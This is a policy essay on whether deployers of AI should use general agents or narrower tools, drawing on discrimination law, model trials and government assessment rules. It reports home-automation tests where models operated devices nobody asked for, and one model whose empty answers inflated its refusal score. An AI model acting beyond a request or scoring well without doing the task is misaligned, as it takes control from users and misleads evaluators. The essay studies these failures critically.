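*Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation* (2025), a study of the EU's restriction on microplastics, tried a more orderly approach. It checked the lower level of description against the higher one by first asking whether the product needed the microplastics' technical function to deliver its service. An applicant therefore could not establish that it needed a function merely by showing that its product had one.

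### Less discriminatory algorithms

In US discrimination law, the alternative to an algorithm is often another algorithm. An employer can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act unintentionally if its hiring test disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex (disparate impact). The employer can defend the test as job related and consistent with business necessity, but an applicant who sues can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

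The outcome again depends on how broadly a court describes those needs. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court referred to an employer's interest in "efficient and trustworthy workmanship". Many tests, interviews and trial shifts might serve that interest. Four justices took a stricter view in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), saying that an alternative had to be equally effective in serving the employer's goals and that its cost was relevant.

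The federal government has since retreated from enforcing these rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the agency that handles employment complaints then told its staff to close any that relied only on disparate impact. But an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring their own cases.

Protection against disparate impact is less secure in lending. Mortgage applicants can rely on the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 to cover disparate impact. For other loans, the protection rests largely on a regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from that regulation. Some states have their own rules.

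Researchers have tried to define a less discriminatory algorithm precisely. Suppose a lender uses algorithm a\*, and someone proposes algorithm a. Let L₁ and L₂ be each algorithm's expected losses (roughly, the average cost of its mistakes) for two groups of applicants, and let D be its unfairness, measured as a gap between the groups. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a is a less discriminatory alternative if:

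L₁(a) ≤ L₁(a\*), L₂(a) ≤ L₂(a\*) and D(a) ≤ D(a\*)

and at least one of the three is strictly smaller. The new algorithm must therefore be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair.

An invented example shows how demanding this definition is. Suppose the lender's algorithm misclassifies 10% of applicants in the first group and 12% in the second, and its approval rates for the two groups differ by 15 percentage points. An alternative misclassifies 10.1% and 9%, and reduces the gap in approval rates to 4 points. The alternative is much fairer and, if the groups are the same size, makes fewer mistakes overall. But it fails the definition because the lender's existing error rate for each group is the threshold, and the alternative is slightly worse for the first group. The definition is also oddly loose in another case, since an algorithm that was more accurate but left the gap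 at 15 points would qualify as "less discriminatory".

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. A major difficulty is that predictive models are hard to compare under a formal definition without held-out data, meaning records that nobody used to build the models. Someone who knows which past borrowers repaid could build a model that looks accurate and fair on those borrowers but does badly on new ones. A lender could then be at fault for not adopting an alternative that looked good only in hindsight.

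They also examine whether firms can realistically search for alternatives in advance. They find that the mathematical and computational limits on an efficient search are weak in a formal sense. A firm therefore can't dismiss the search as impossible, though it may not find the best algorithm.

Anyone applying a reasonableness standard would still have to decide what the business goal is. A lender could say that it wants to reproduce its current credit scores, to predict who will repay, or to lend profitably. The first goal would exclude almost any new model, while the second would allow models that use different information about applicants. Under the third, the lender might also consider smaller first loans, or a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes cost it little. The law lets lenders pursue profit, but that doesn't mean they need their current scores to do so.

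The 2026 definition comes with a statistical test for whether any less discriminatory alternative exists. The test starts from the hypothesis that there is none and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. With few records, the test may miss an alternative that does exist, so a lender should not treat a failure to find one as proof that it has the best algorithm. Wetland law instead starts from the presumption that an alternative exists.

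The "selective labels" in the paper's title are another obstacle. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no repayment records for those it turned down. Similarly, if the benefits office ran only a general agent for a year, it would know how often the agent misread a form, but not how well the form reader would have done on the same forms.

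## Does the task need a general agent, and how can that be tested?

To find out whether a narrower option is good enough, someone has to try it on the same work as the general agent. Researchers published several such trials in 2026. Some replaced the agent's model with a smaller one, and others replaced its planning with steps that people had set in advance. These changes affect risk differently. An agent running on a smaller model costs less but can still reach every account its user has connected, while a fixed workflow can take only the steps its designers built into it.

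### The 40 to 70% estimate

An agent calls a language model many times during a task, for example to interpret a request, choose a tool or write a summary. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of these calls small models could take over in three open-source agent frameworks. Their estimates were about 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with agents in roles such as engineer and tester; 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots.

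These figures are the authors' judgements of which calls in each framework a specialised small model could reliably handle. In MetaGPT, for example, they assigned routine code and template-based documents to small models, and architecture and debugging to large ones. They report no trial in which small models took over the calls. The authors work at the chip maker NVIDIA and their evidence includes its small models, though they present the views as their own.

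They reason that an agent uses only a little of what a large model can do. Long prompts confine the model to a few jobs, and its output has to fit a strict format that other software can read. A small model trained on those jobs and that format might do as well for much less money. By "small" they mean a model that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

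Even if the estimates are right, they apply to individual calls rather than whole tasks. If small models handled 70% of Cradle's calls, Cradle would still control the whole computer, and a large model would still make the harder decisions.

### Smaller models in a working system

Belcak and colleagues also proposed a procedure for switching to small models: record an agent's calls, group them into tasks, and find or train a small model for each task. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tried this on Wactorz, open-source software that controls devices in homes and offices. They tested nine ready-made models on five types of call.

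The table compares Gemma4 26B, the best all-round model that ran on the researchers' own computer, with two commercial Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.

| Type of call | Test cases | Gemma4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what kind of request it is | 36 | 92% | 81% | 94% |
| Choose a type of home action | 28 | 96% | 93% | 93% |
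| Operate the devices | 116 | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88% | 82% | 84% |
| Write the code for it | 50 | 80% | 94% | 100% |

Only the differences in writing code were statistically significant. On operating devices, Sonnet 5 got five cases right that Gemma4 26B got wrong, and the reverse never happened, so a larger test might well have found a significant difference there too. Gemma4 26B is also bigger than the models Belcak and colleagues count as small, although it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time.

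The researchers then sent 46 requests to a live installation and had a person judge the results. They set aside three requests that ran into faults outside the models. The system succeeded on 39 of the other 43 when a leading model handled every call. It also succeeded on 39 when the leading model did only the planning and code writing, at 28% of the cost. It succeeded on 35 when local models handled every call.

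The leading model was sometimes the less safe choice. When asked to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door there opened, the setup that used the leading model throughout switched on every light in the house, while the setups with local models replied that there was no door sensor.

Some of the smaller models failed badly in ways that would not be visible in an average score. When a request named a device that did not exist at that site, one model operated something anyway 87% of the time. Another returned an empty answer to every device request, so it scored perfectly on the requests it should have refused. A deployer should therefore test the requests a system should carry out separately from those it should refuse.

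Several live requests needed no new code because Wactorz matched them to a ready-made recipe. The hardest type of call therefore mattered less in live use than expected from the test cases.

### Models tuned for one task

Tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters rivalled leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction, which means identifying how people or things in a text are connected. The leading models were given only instructions, with no examples. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), the best tuned open model marked essays about as well as GPT-5-mini and nearly as well as larger commercial models.

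The result of comparing a small model with a leading one can depend on which leading model the researchers choose. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but lower than Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). A deployer that needed a score of at least 0.80 could use any of the three.

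Some companies present small models as helpers for a leading model. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe small models for jobs such as screening prompts and choosing tools, to run on a chip that their start-up has designed but not yet made. They compared their agent model with open models of similar size, so their results don't show that it could replace a leading model.

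### Fixed steps against an agent's own plan

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed workflows with agents on 19 sets of test problems in areas such as finance, health and planning. Both used the same language model and tools. The workflows followed steps the researchers had written, while the agents decided after each step what to do next. The workflows averaged 0.64 for correctness, compared with 0.56 for the agents, and cost less than half as much.

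Some of the largest gaps were in calculations with set rules. On questions about financial data, the workflow scored 0.75 and the agent 0.32. On tax problems, the scores were 0.50 and 0.15, so even the workflow was wrong half the time. The agents did better on seven of the 19 sets, including simulated customer service for a retailer, where they scored 0.56 and the workflow 0.52.

The comparison favoured the workflows because the researchers spent about six weeks building and refining them but gave the agents a standard prompt. An office without that time or skill might not get the same result.

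On three sets of problems, a single call to the model with no tools beat both the workflow and the agent. When the researchers had software write workflows automatically, three of the tasks needed only ordinary code that never called a language model. A deployer that compared an agent only with a workflow would miss both of these simpler options.

Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, tested an agent against an ordinary script on a real clerical job, fetching breast-scan reports from a laboratory's website for a doctor in Brazil. They ran both systems on the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. The script decided correctly on 98.9% of the documents and the agent on 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207, and each report cost about six times as much with the agent.

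In the first round the agent missed five reports it should have collected, and in the second it missed none, although the patients and instructions were the same. One good run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do as well next time.

The website kept the same layout throughout, so the study could not test the agent's main supposed advantage, its ability to cope when a page changes. The researchers also ran the agent on a light model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model might have done better. A deployer that expects frequent changes could run the agent and the script on an altered copy of the page, count how often each fails, and measure how long someone takes to repair the script.

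### Where the general option did better

Small models fall much further behind large ones on long tasks than on short ones. In research at Meta for *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded how long experts needed for each of 753 search and coding tasks, and gave the tasks to agents running on four sizes of the same model. On tasks that took an expert up to six seconds, the smallest agent succeeded about 90% as often as the largest. On tasks that took between 12.5 minutes and an hour, it succeeded about 21% as often.

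In another experiment, each agent proposed a plan for a task, and the researchers' system picked the agent whose plan offered the best balance of expected quality and cost. This cut use of the largest agent by 52% and slightly raised the success rate.

A larger model can also improve results at little extra cost. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching the same agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate on 40 tasks by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points, depending on its instructions, and cost about three cents more per task. Only the largest gain remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

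Specialised training does not guarantee an advantage. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a model tuned for medicine was worse at interpreting medical jargon than its general counterpart, and more overconfident about it. In *ELBench* (2026), neither of the two education models ranked first in either education module, and general models had matched or passed them through ordinary updates within months of the education models' release. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 24 general models averaged 37.3% on questions about scientific experiments and four science models averaged 25.0%, although the two groups also differed in size and training.

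General models now do some work that specialised models used to do. The developer's report on *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a very large model for science, compares it with a specialised biology model trained on essentially the same biological data. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task, and the specialised model scored 2.57. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models had designed new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In an alternatives analysis, that project would count as a combination of general and specialised models.

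A regulator therefore shouldn't presume that the specialised tool is more accurate. But most of this evidence is about how capable the model is, and a capable general model doesn't have to run as an agent. A hospital might need the best available model to read difficult scans and still have no reason to connect it to the staff's email.

### The cost of building and joining narrow tools

Belcak and colleagues suggest that tuning a small model takes 10,000 to 100,000 examples. A dental practice with forty emails a day would need 250 days to collect even 10,000, and would have to remove patients' personal details first. They also concede that a specialised model can be harder to keep fully used than a shared general one, and that running it takes skilled staff. They consider it still undecided whether small models are cheaper overall.

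Some narrow options need less work. The home-automation trial, for example, used models that anyone could download. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, argues that building a specialised model from scratch adds less as general models improve, and that fine-tuning a general model will be good enough for more and more tasks.

When tools are joined together, errors can build up between them, as in the benefits office. But errors can also build up in a general agent, because it too works in steps. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) calculate that an agent that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time gets all four right only about 66% of the time. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites research in which success fell as the number of steps rose, even for the strongest models, although larger models were more reliable at each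 step.

The number of steps can therefore matter as much as the quality of the model. Suppose a combination of narrow tools needs four steps and gets each right 97% of the time, while a general agent needs twelve steps and gets each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chances of finishing without one are:

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885 for the combination, and 0.99¹² ≈ 0.886 for the agent

The agent is a third as likely to make a mistake at any one step, but the two are equally reliable overall, so a deployer has to run both from start to finish to know which is better.

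Systems of several agents have failed through poor coordination as well as poor answers, according to work cited in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, built a system that answers questions from public data in four stages: clarifying the question, finding a dataset, analysing it and writing a report. Dividing the work this way helped even the strongest of the five models they tried. They counted between 243 and 280 severe failures when they removed the data-finding or analysis stage, while removing either of the other two mainly lowered the quality of the answers. A deployer considering a combination should check what happens when each part fails.

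Very small models are better suited to single steps than to whole sequences of steps. *Herding CATs* (2026) tested 22 models on consumer hardware and found that those with fewer than 3 billion parameters sometimes chose the right tool but could not reliably carry out several steps in order. Training also mattered, as some 4-billion-parameter models trained to use tools beat 27-billion-parameter models without that training.

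### Tasks nobody has listed

A deployer can't list every task it will have next year. A narrow tool is likely to fail on a request its designers did not foresee, while a general agent will at least attempt it. Some evidence suggests that tuning makes such failures more likely. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, for grading text in an unfamiliar area, large models without tuning were a better choice than models tuned on a different area.

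Belova and colleagues would handle new tasks by adding specialist models to a library, without retraining the existing ones. This reduces the need for a large general-purpose model, but the system would still use a small one to assign work to the specialists. Each new specialist also takes time to build.

Benthall and Clark think that organisations may need general models less as they gain experience. They argue that simpler models can often take over once an organisation has specified its goals well and can test whether a system meets them. Combined with Belcak and colleagues' procedure, this suggests that an organisation could treat a general agent as temporary. The organisation would record what people ask the agent to do, find the tasks that recur, and move those to narrower tools.

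The argument from unforeseen tasks also has a weakness, because if nobody foresaw a task, nobody tested the agent on it. An agent that attempts any task is useful when a bad attempt does little harm, such as a poor draft that a caseworker can discard, but it is dangerous when the attempt includes sending a payment. In the Wactorz tests, models given an impossible request often operated a different device instead of refusing.

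A deployer could send requests not covered by the stated purpose to staff, or to a general model that can write drafts but cannot act. It could add a task to the stated purpose after testing the system on it. This takes staff time, and a research group whose requests are nearly all new could need enough of it to justify a general agent.

### The Agency Justification Record

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether a task needs an agent before anyone builds the system. A team would fill in an Agency Justification Record to check whether the task meets most of six criteria. The paper applies this method to two examples.

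The first is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating agent directs three others, which compare medication records, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft the patient's instructions. The second is an agent that would comment on proposed changes to a company's software.

| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| The team cannot fix the steps in advance | Yes, there are many exceptions | No, the checks are mostly routine |
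| The system must interpret unstructured information | Yes, such as clinical notes and insurers' letters | No, the rules are explicit |
| It must act across several systems | Yes, including health records and insurers' systems | No, it only reads code changes |
| People can check its progress | Yes, for example through a clinician's sign-off | Yes, through the accuracy of its comments |
| The team can limit the harm | Yes, a clinician must approve the discharge | Yes, a developer checks comments before they appear |
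| It has a measurable advantage to prove | Yes, at least 20% fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patients | No, the expected gain is too small |

The discharge agent meets all six criteria. The code-review agent meets two, so the team would use a single model in a simple pipeline and keep the record as its explanation.

Even if the task meets every criterion, a team should not use an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, nobody can verify the outcomes, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. It also should not use several agents just because the design looks neat.

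The last criterion in the table is the most useful when a deployer has already made up its mind. A team cannot know before building an agent whether the agent will cut delays by 20%, but if it writes that target down beforehand, it cannot decide afterwards that 5% was enough.

The 20% target is weak because it compares the agent with the hospital's existing process, so the agent could pass even if a fixed workflow would have cut delays just as much. GAO rejected similar reasoning at Fort Riley, where the Army credited bundling with savings that competition would probably have produced anyway. A stricter record would require the agent to beat the best narrower option by a stated margin on the same kinds of cases.

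The record also relies on the team's own description of the task. Bundling more jobs and systems into that task would help an agent pass, because it makes the first and third criteria easier to meet. The discharge system already has three parts, and the team could fill in a separate record for each, much as Kelly told his office to assess the resort one component at a time. Comparing two medication lists might need only a narrow tool, even if arguing with an insurer needs an agent.

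It is also unclear why the discharge agent passes when high-stakes actions are supposed to disqualify an agent. The paper's reason seems to be that the agent is not allowed to sign discharge orders, change standing medication orders or send instructions to patients. The verdict therefore holds only while those restrictions remain in place.

The team that wants the agent also judges whether the agent is justified. The method was developed with advice from two senior practitioners, and testing it on real systems is the planned next step, so nobody yet knows how often it would lead a team to change its plans.

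### Does a restricted general model count as an alternative?

Relins and Birks prefer narrow tools only where a police force has the data, methods and expertise to build one, and they accept that often a force will not have these. But they call for a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have found ways to test it in the settings where officers would use it. Under their proposals, a force that could not find a narrow tool would still have to wait before deploying a general agent.

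Part of their reason is that a task's importance can change after the system has done it. A summary of an incident report seems routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. A force that lists its tasks should therefore ask who will rely on each output.

Their rule that the classification follows the model also applies to combinations, so they would treat a whole chain as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model performs any step in it. This would cover Kumar and colleagues' fixed workflows and every version of the home-automation system. It would arguably cover tuned versions of Llama, since Relins and Birks name Llama as a general-purpose model. Of the narrower options tested in these trials, ordinary code, such as the script that fetched the scan reports, would clearly not count as general-purpose AI.

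The rule rests largely on the claim that nobody can measure the accuracy of open-ended output. The home-automation trial shows that accuracy is easier to measure when a general model has a limited set of answers. In one type of call, the model sorted each request into one of four categories, so the researchers could mark every answer right or wrong. A police force could likewise mark the answers of a general model that sorted reports into categories, and compare its error rates for different groups of people.

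Other results from the same trial support Relins and Birks. When requests named devices that were not there, the models still issued 70 commands, 53 of them for real devices the user had not asked for. Allowing the models to name only real devices would not have stopped those 53, because limiting a system's options does not make it choose correctly among them. Relins and Birks also warn that a test result applies to one version of a model, so a deployer would have to repeat its tests when the supplier updates the model.

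They also don't think that human review solves the problem. An officer may have to redo a long and fluent analysis to find a mistake in it, which uses up the time the system was meant to save. This is less of a worry for a two-line reply about an appointment, which a receptionist can check against the diary.

Their rule makes more sense for deciding how much testing a product needs than for deciding whether it belongs in the comparison. If a regulator used it for both, a deployer could argue that a tightly restricted booking assistant and an agent with access to the payment account were the same kind of system, so the deployer had no narrower alternative to consider.

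However, the restriction must be real. An assistant that is connected to the payment account and merely told not to use it should not count as a separate option.

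## What do current rules make AI deployers say about purpose and alternatives?

The Agency Justification Record is voluntary, but several governments already require their own staff to write a similar record before using AI for important work. Whether staff have to consider a narrower tool depends largely on the wording of the question they must answer.

Australia's wording is in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). Canada uses a scored questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current US federal instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025.

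| | Australia | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must assess** | Federal agencies whose AI could do more than insignificant harm, influence administrative decisions, reach the public without human review, or use personal data | Federal departments that automate all or part of an administrative decision | Federal agencies whose AI is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety |
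| **What they write about purpose and alternatives** | The problem, how AI will address it, and "non-AI alternatives" | The "reasons for automation" | The intended purpose, and the benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" |
| **Who checks** | An approving officer | The Secretariat, and anyone who reads the published result | A reviewer in the same agency who did not help develop the AI |

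### Australia's problem-first question

Australian government staff describe the problem before they state the purpose of the AI. The Digital Transformation Agency tells them at this stage, "Do not describe how you plan to fix the problem." Its example is an agency that receives too many public submissions to engage with them properly in time. Staff then explain how AI would help and briefly outline alternatives without AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency says may be cheaper, safer or more reliable.

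Under these instructions, the benefits office could write that claimants wait nine days for a reply, but not that it needs a general agent. It might list more caseworkers, standard letters and an online status page as alternatives. It could leave out the form reader and the smaller model in a fixed workflow, because both use AI. Elsewhere the office has to name the type of AI it plans to use, such as generative AI or computer vision, but the guidance does not call for a comparison between types.

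Comparing AI with non-AI options is still useful. The script that fetched breast-scan reports in Brazil was ordinary software, and it outperformed the agent. But an office that compares a general agent only with hiring people learns nothing about the options in between.

The form also asks about the solution before the problem. An earlier part asks for the name of the AI project, a short account of how the agency will use AI, and the type of technology. The guidance also allows the "problem" to be that an agency is not taking full advantage of an opportunity to work better, so an office could write that it is missing the opportunity to use agents. This would arguably break the instruction not to describe the solution, but the approving officer would have to notice the violation.

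A project officer from the business area that wants the AI can complete the assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests dividing responsibilities among several officers where feasible and leaves agencies to decide whether to consult experts. It presents considering alternatives as a way to make a better-informed decision, so agencies must consider them, as under NEPA, but don't have to choose the safest.

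### Canada's score

Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Its questions about reasons for automation concern whether to automate a decision, rather than which kind of system to use.

The answers put each project at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement in decisions. In the version online in May 2024, a project could receive up to 126 risk points, but the only question about the system's capabilities carried none, so a system with more abilities did not score higher for that reason alone. Ten questions about data carried up to 44 points, so a general agent that used more sensitive files than a form reader might have scored higher on those questions.

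A department can cut its risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation measures, such as audits and a way for people to challenge decisions. A project with 70 risk points is at 56% of the maximum, which is level III. The deduction lowers it to 59.5 points, or 47%, which is level II. Choosing a narrower tool does not by itself earn a deduction, although it might change some of the other answers.

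Canada's approach is easier for outsiders to check because departments must publish their final results. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish their assessments. A researcher could read the Canadian results and count how many departments gave a reason for automation that a simpler system would also have satisfied. That count would be more useful than another comparison of forms, because the wording of a requirement is weak evidence of how carefully officials respond to it.

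### From "alternative strategies" to "existing agency processes"

In the United States, an agency needs an assessment only for "high-impact" AI. A benefits office that used an agent to decide claims would clearly need one. If the agent only sorted the mail, the office could argue that it didn't need one because no decision depended on the agent's output.

The comparison with "existing agency processes" has the same weakness as the 20% target for the hospital discharge agent. The benefits office could satisfy this requirement by showing that a general agent was faster than people reading letters, even if a form reader would also be faster than them.

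The previous memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was slightly more demanding. An agency that could not quantify the benefit had to show that AI was better suited to the task than "alternative strategies". An agency that could measure a benefit, such as shorter waits, did not have to make this comparison, and the alternatives were probably limited to strategies without AI. The 2024 memo also directed agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. Under the 2025 memo, an official signs to accept the risk.

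Another passage in the 2025 memo comes closer to favouring narrower systems. Agencies' internal policies should aim, "where possible", to promote models that need less data and computing power and are easier to explain. Smaller models would often fit that description. But the passage covers general technology policy, and agencies do not have to apply it when assessing a particular system. It also does little to limit which accounts an agent can reach.

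The internal reviewer must identify any gaps in the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt, so an agency can try a general agent before comparing it with alternatives.

How an agency describes its use of AI can also determine whether it needs an assessment. OMB presumes AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening decisions. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, said AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency that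 describes its tool as support for a human recruiter may therefore never have to answer OMB's question about purpose.

### Advice to compare AI systems with each other

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, gives public agencies more demanding advice. In *To AI or Not to AI*, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) tell agencies to start with a problem that matters to the public, record how things stand now and set measurable goals. An agency should list possible solutions, including keeping things as they are, only after these steps. It should judge the AI options on the evidence that they work, the quality of the data, its own readiness and the risks. If a vendor cannot or will not answer its questions, the agency should treat that as a warning.

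One of their examples is a system that California bought during the COVID-19 pandemic to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It led the state to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate. For this kind of work, they suggest alternatives such as simple rules that flag unusual data, software that makes human review easier, and two-factor authentication to stop people from claiming under someone else's name.

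Srinivasan and Laird also say that agencies can use their method to compare AI systems with each other. For example, an agency that wants a chatbot could compare one that writes its own answers with one that uses a language model only to interpret the question and then gives a prewritten reply. The second is close to a fixed workflow. It cannot invent a rule about who qualifies for a benefit, but it can still pick the wrong reply.

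The guide is advisory, so agencies can skip this comparison. The guide does not try to list the forms AI can take, and its "alternatives to AI" are all options without AI. An agency could therefore follow most of it and still overlook a narrower AI tool.

Some US states have binding rules with a similar aim. According to Srinivasan and Laird, Virginia's policy allows a state agency to use AI only if it determines that AI is the best of several solutions it has considered, and it must also analyse the costs and benefits of the alternatives to AI. This is closer to a duty to choose than anything in the three national systems, but it too seems to compare AI only with non-AI options. Under California's guidance, state agencies should research the problem and survey the market for a range of solutions before they buy generative AI. The survey could easily turn up narrower products, but the agency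 would still have to decide whether to give them serious consideration.

### Purpose rules in data protection law

Private companies do not have to complete any of these government assessments, but UK and EU data protection law requires them to have a specific purpose for any personal data they use, a rule called purpose limitation. A related rule, data minimisation, restricts the data to what is "necessary" for that purpose. The UK based its law on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has the same principles.

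The dental practice's booking assistant needs patients' names, contact details and appointments, but not their X-rays or payment history. If the practice gave the assistant's purpose as "running the practice efficiently", however, it could argue that a general agent needed all of this data.

Bundling tasks into one purpose can therefore help the buyer of a general agent by ruling out narrow tools and by seeming to justify access to more personal data, since at least one of the tasks will need each file. If a regulator made the practice state separate purposes for bookings and refunds, it would be easier to see which data each needed, and that a booking assistant would be enough for the bookings.

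California's privacy regulations deal with vague purposes more directly. Since January 2026, businesses covered by the state's privacy law have had to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, such as using automated technology to make significant decisions about people. They must state a specific purpose and cannot use generic descriptions such as improving services or security. "Help staff with any task" would probably fail this test. But a business could pass it with a long list of specific tasks, so the rule does not prevent bundling.

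### The Information Commissioner's warning

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), listed the risk that organisations would set their purposes "too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents". The ICO explains in the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* that specifying a purpose for each stage of processing helps an organisation understand what it is doing and show that it complies. An organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

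In the benefits office, sorting the mail might require only the first page of each letter, while drafting a reply might require the claimant's whole file. If the office stated a single purpose for all the agent's work, it could give the agent the whole file from the start.

A narrow purpose may not keep an agent away from sensitive information. The ICO warns that an agent could, for example, infer facts about someone's health even if its purpose is unrelated to health. This could easily happen when an agent reads letters from people who claim benefits because they are ill. The ICO tells organisations to check for this in advance.

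The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access agents should have. Many wanted organisations or users to choose at the outset what an agent may see for a specific purpose, and some suggested granting more access once the system was shown to work. Others preferred to give an agent more information from the start because context helps it perform better.

According to the ICO, several focused agents, each trained for a particular task, might be more accurate than a single agent, but it could be harder to find out what data they used and where they made decisions. People might then struggle to exercise their rights over their own data. If the benefits office chose a combination, it would need records of how each letter passed through every tool.

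The January report has no legal force. The ICO said it was neither guidance nor a statement of formal expectations, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. In October 2026, the ICO published its current reading of the law on agents and asked developers and deployers for evidence by November 20. Purpose limitation was among the topics, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described its AI guidance as forthcoming.

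There is also pressure to make the rules easier to meet. The UK government's call for evidence *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* notes that organisations have reported difficulties with purpose limitation and data minimisation when they develop and adopt AI.

### Are access settings the real issue?

Osmond and Jego (2026) think the ICO's concern about broad purposes is misplaced. They argue in *Mind the Gap* that an agent's purpose cannot be too wide in itself, because its instructions and tools determine what it can do. In their view, if an agent reads personal data it does not need, a developer has failed to restrict its access. They want regulators to focus on permissions and sandboxing, meaning running the agent in an environment that limits what it can affect.

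A careful statement of purpose protects nobody if the agent can open every file. A regulator can also check a list of connected accounts more easily than a company's intentions. The ICO would probably agree with much of this, since it recommends selecting an agent's tools and databases carefully. It compares this advice to the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access needed for the job.

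In data protection law, the purpose is the organisation's reason for using the data, but Osmond and Jego treat it as something inside the software. A regulator needs to know the organisation's reason to judge the settings. Whether the dental practice's agent should have access to the payment account depends on whether handling payments is part of its job. If the practice says the agent's job is whatever comes up, it is hard to call any setting excessive.

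They also overstate how firmly instructions control an agent. They describe an agent as "strictly bound" by its instructions and tools, but in the same paper they stress that nobody can foresee the steps it will take. In the Wactorz home-automation tests, models operated devices the user had not asked them to operate.

Deployers are also responsible for what an agent can access. The ICO notes that many agents let their deployers control what the agents can see and do. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. A regulator could ask the deployer for the agent's purpose and a list of its connected accounts, then check that each account serves that purpose.

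### Does any rule make a private deployer compare?

None of these rules expressly requires a private company to compare a general agent with narrower AI. The duties that mention alternatives bind public bodies, while the duties on private companies concern personal data. Stevens & Bolton, a UK law firm, notes that neither the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 nor the EU AI Act expressly addresses agentic AI, although both contain relevant themes. The AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which is separate from whether a narrower system could serve that purpose.

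A legislature that wanted to require the comparison would also have to decide which systems the requirement covered. Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations.

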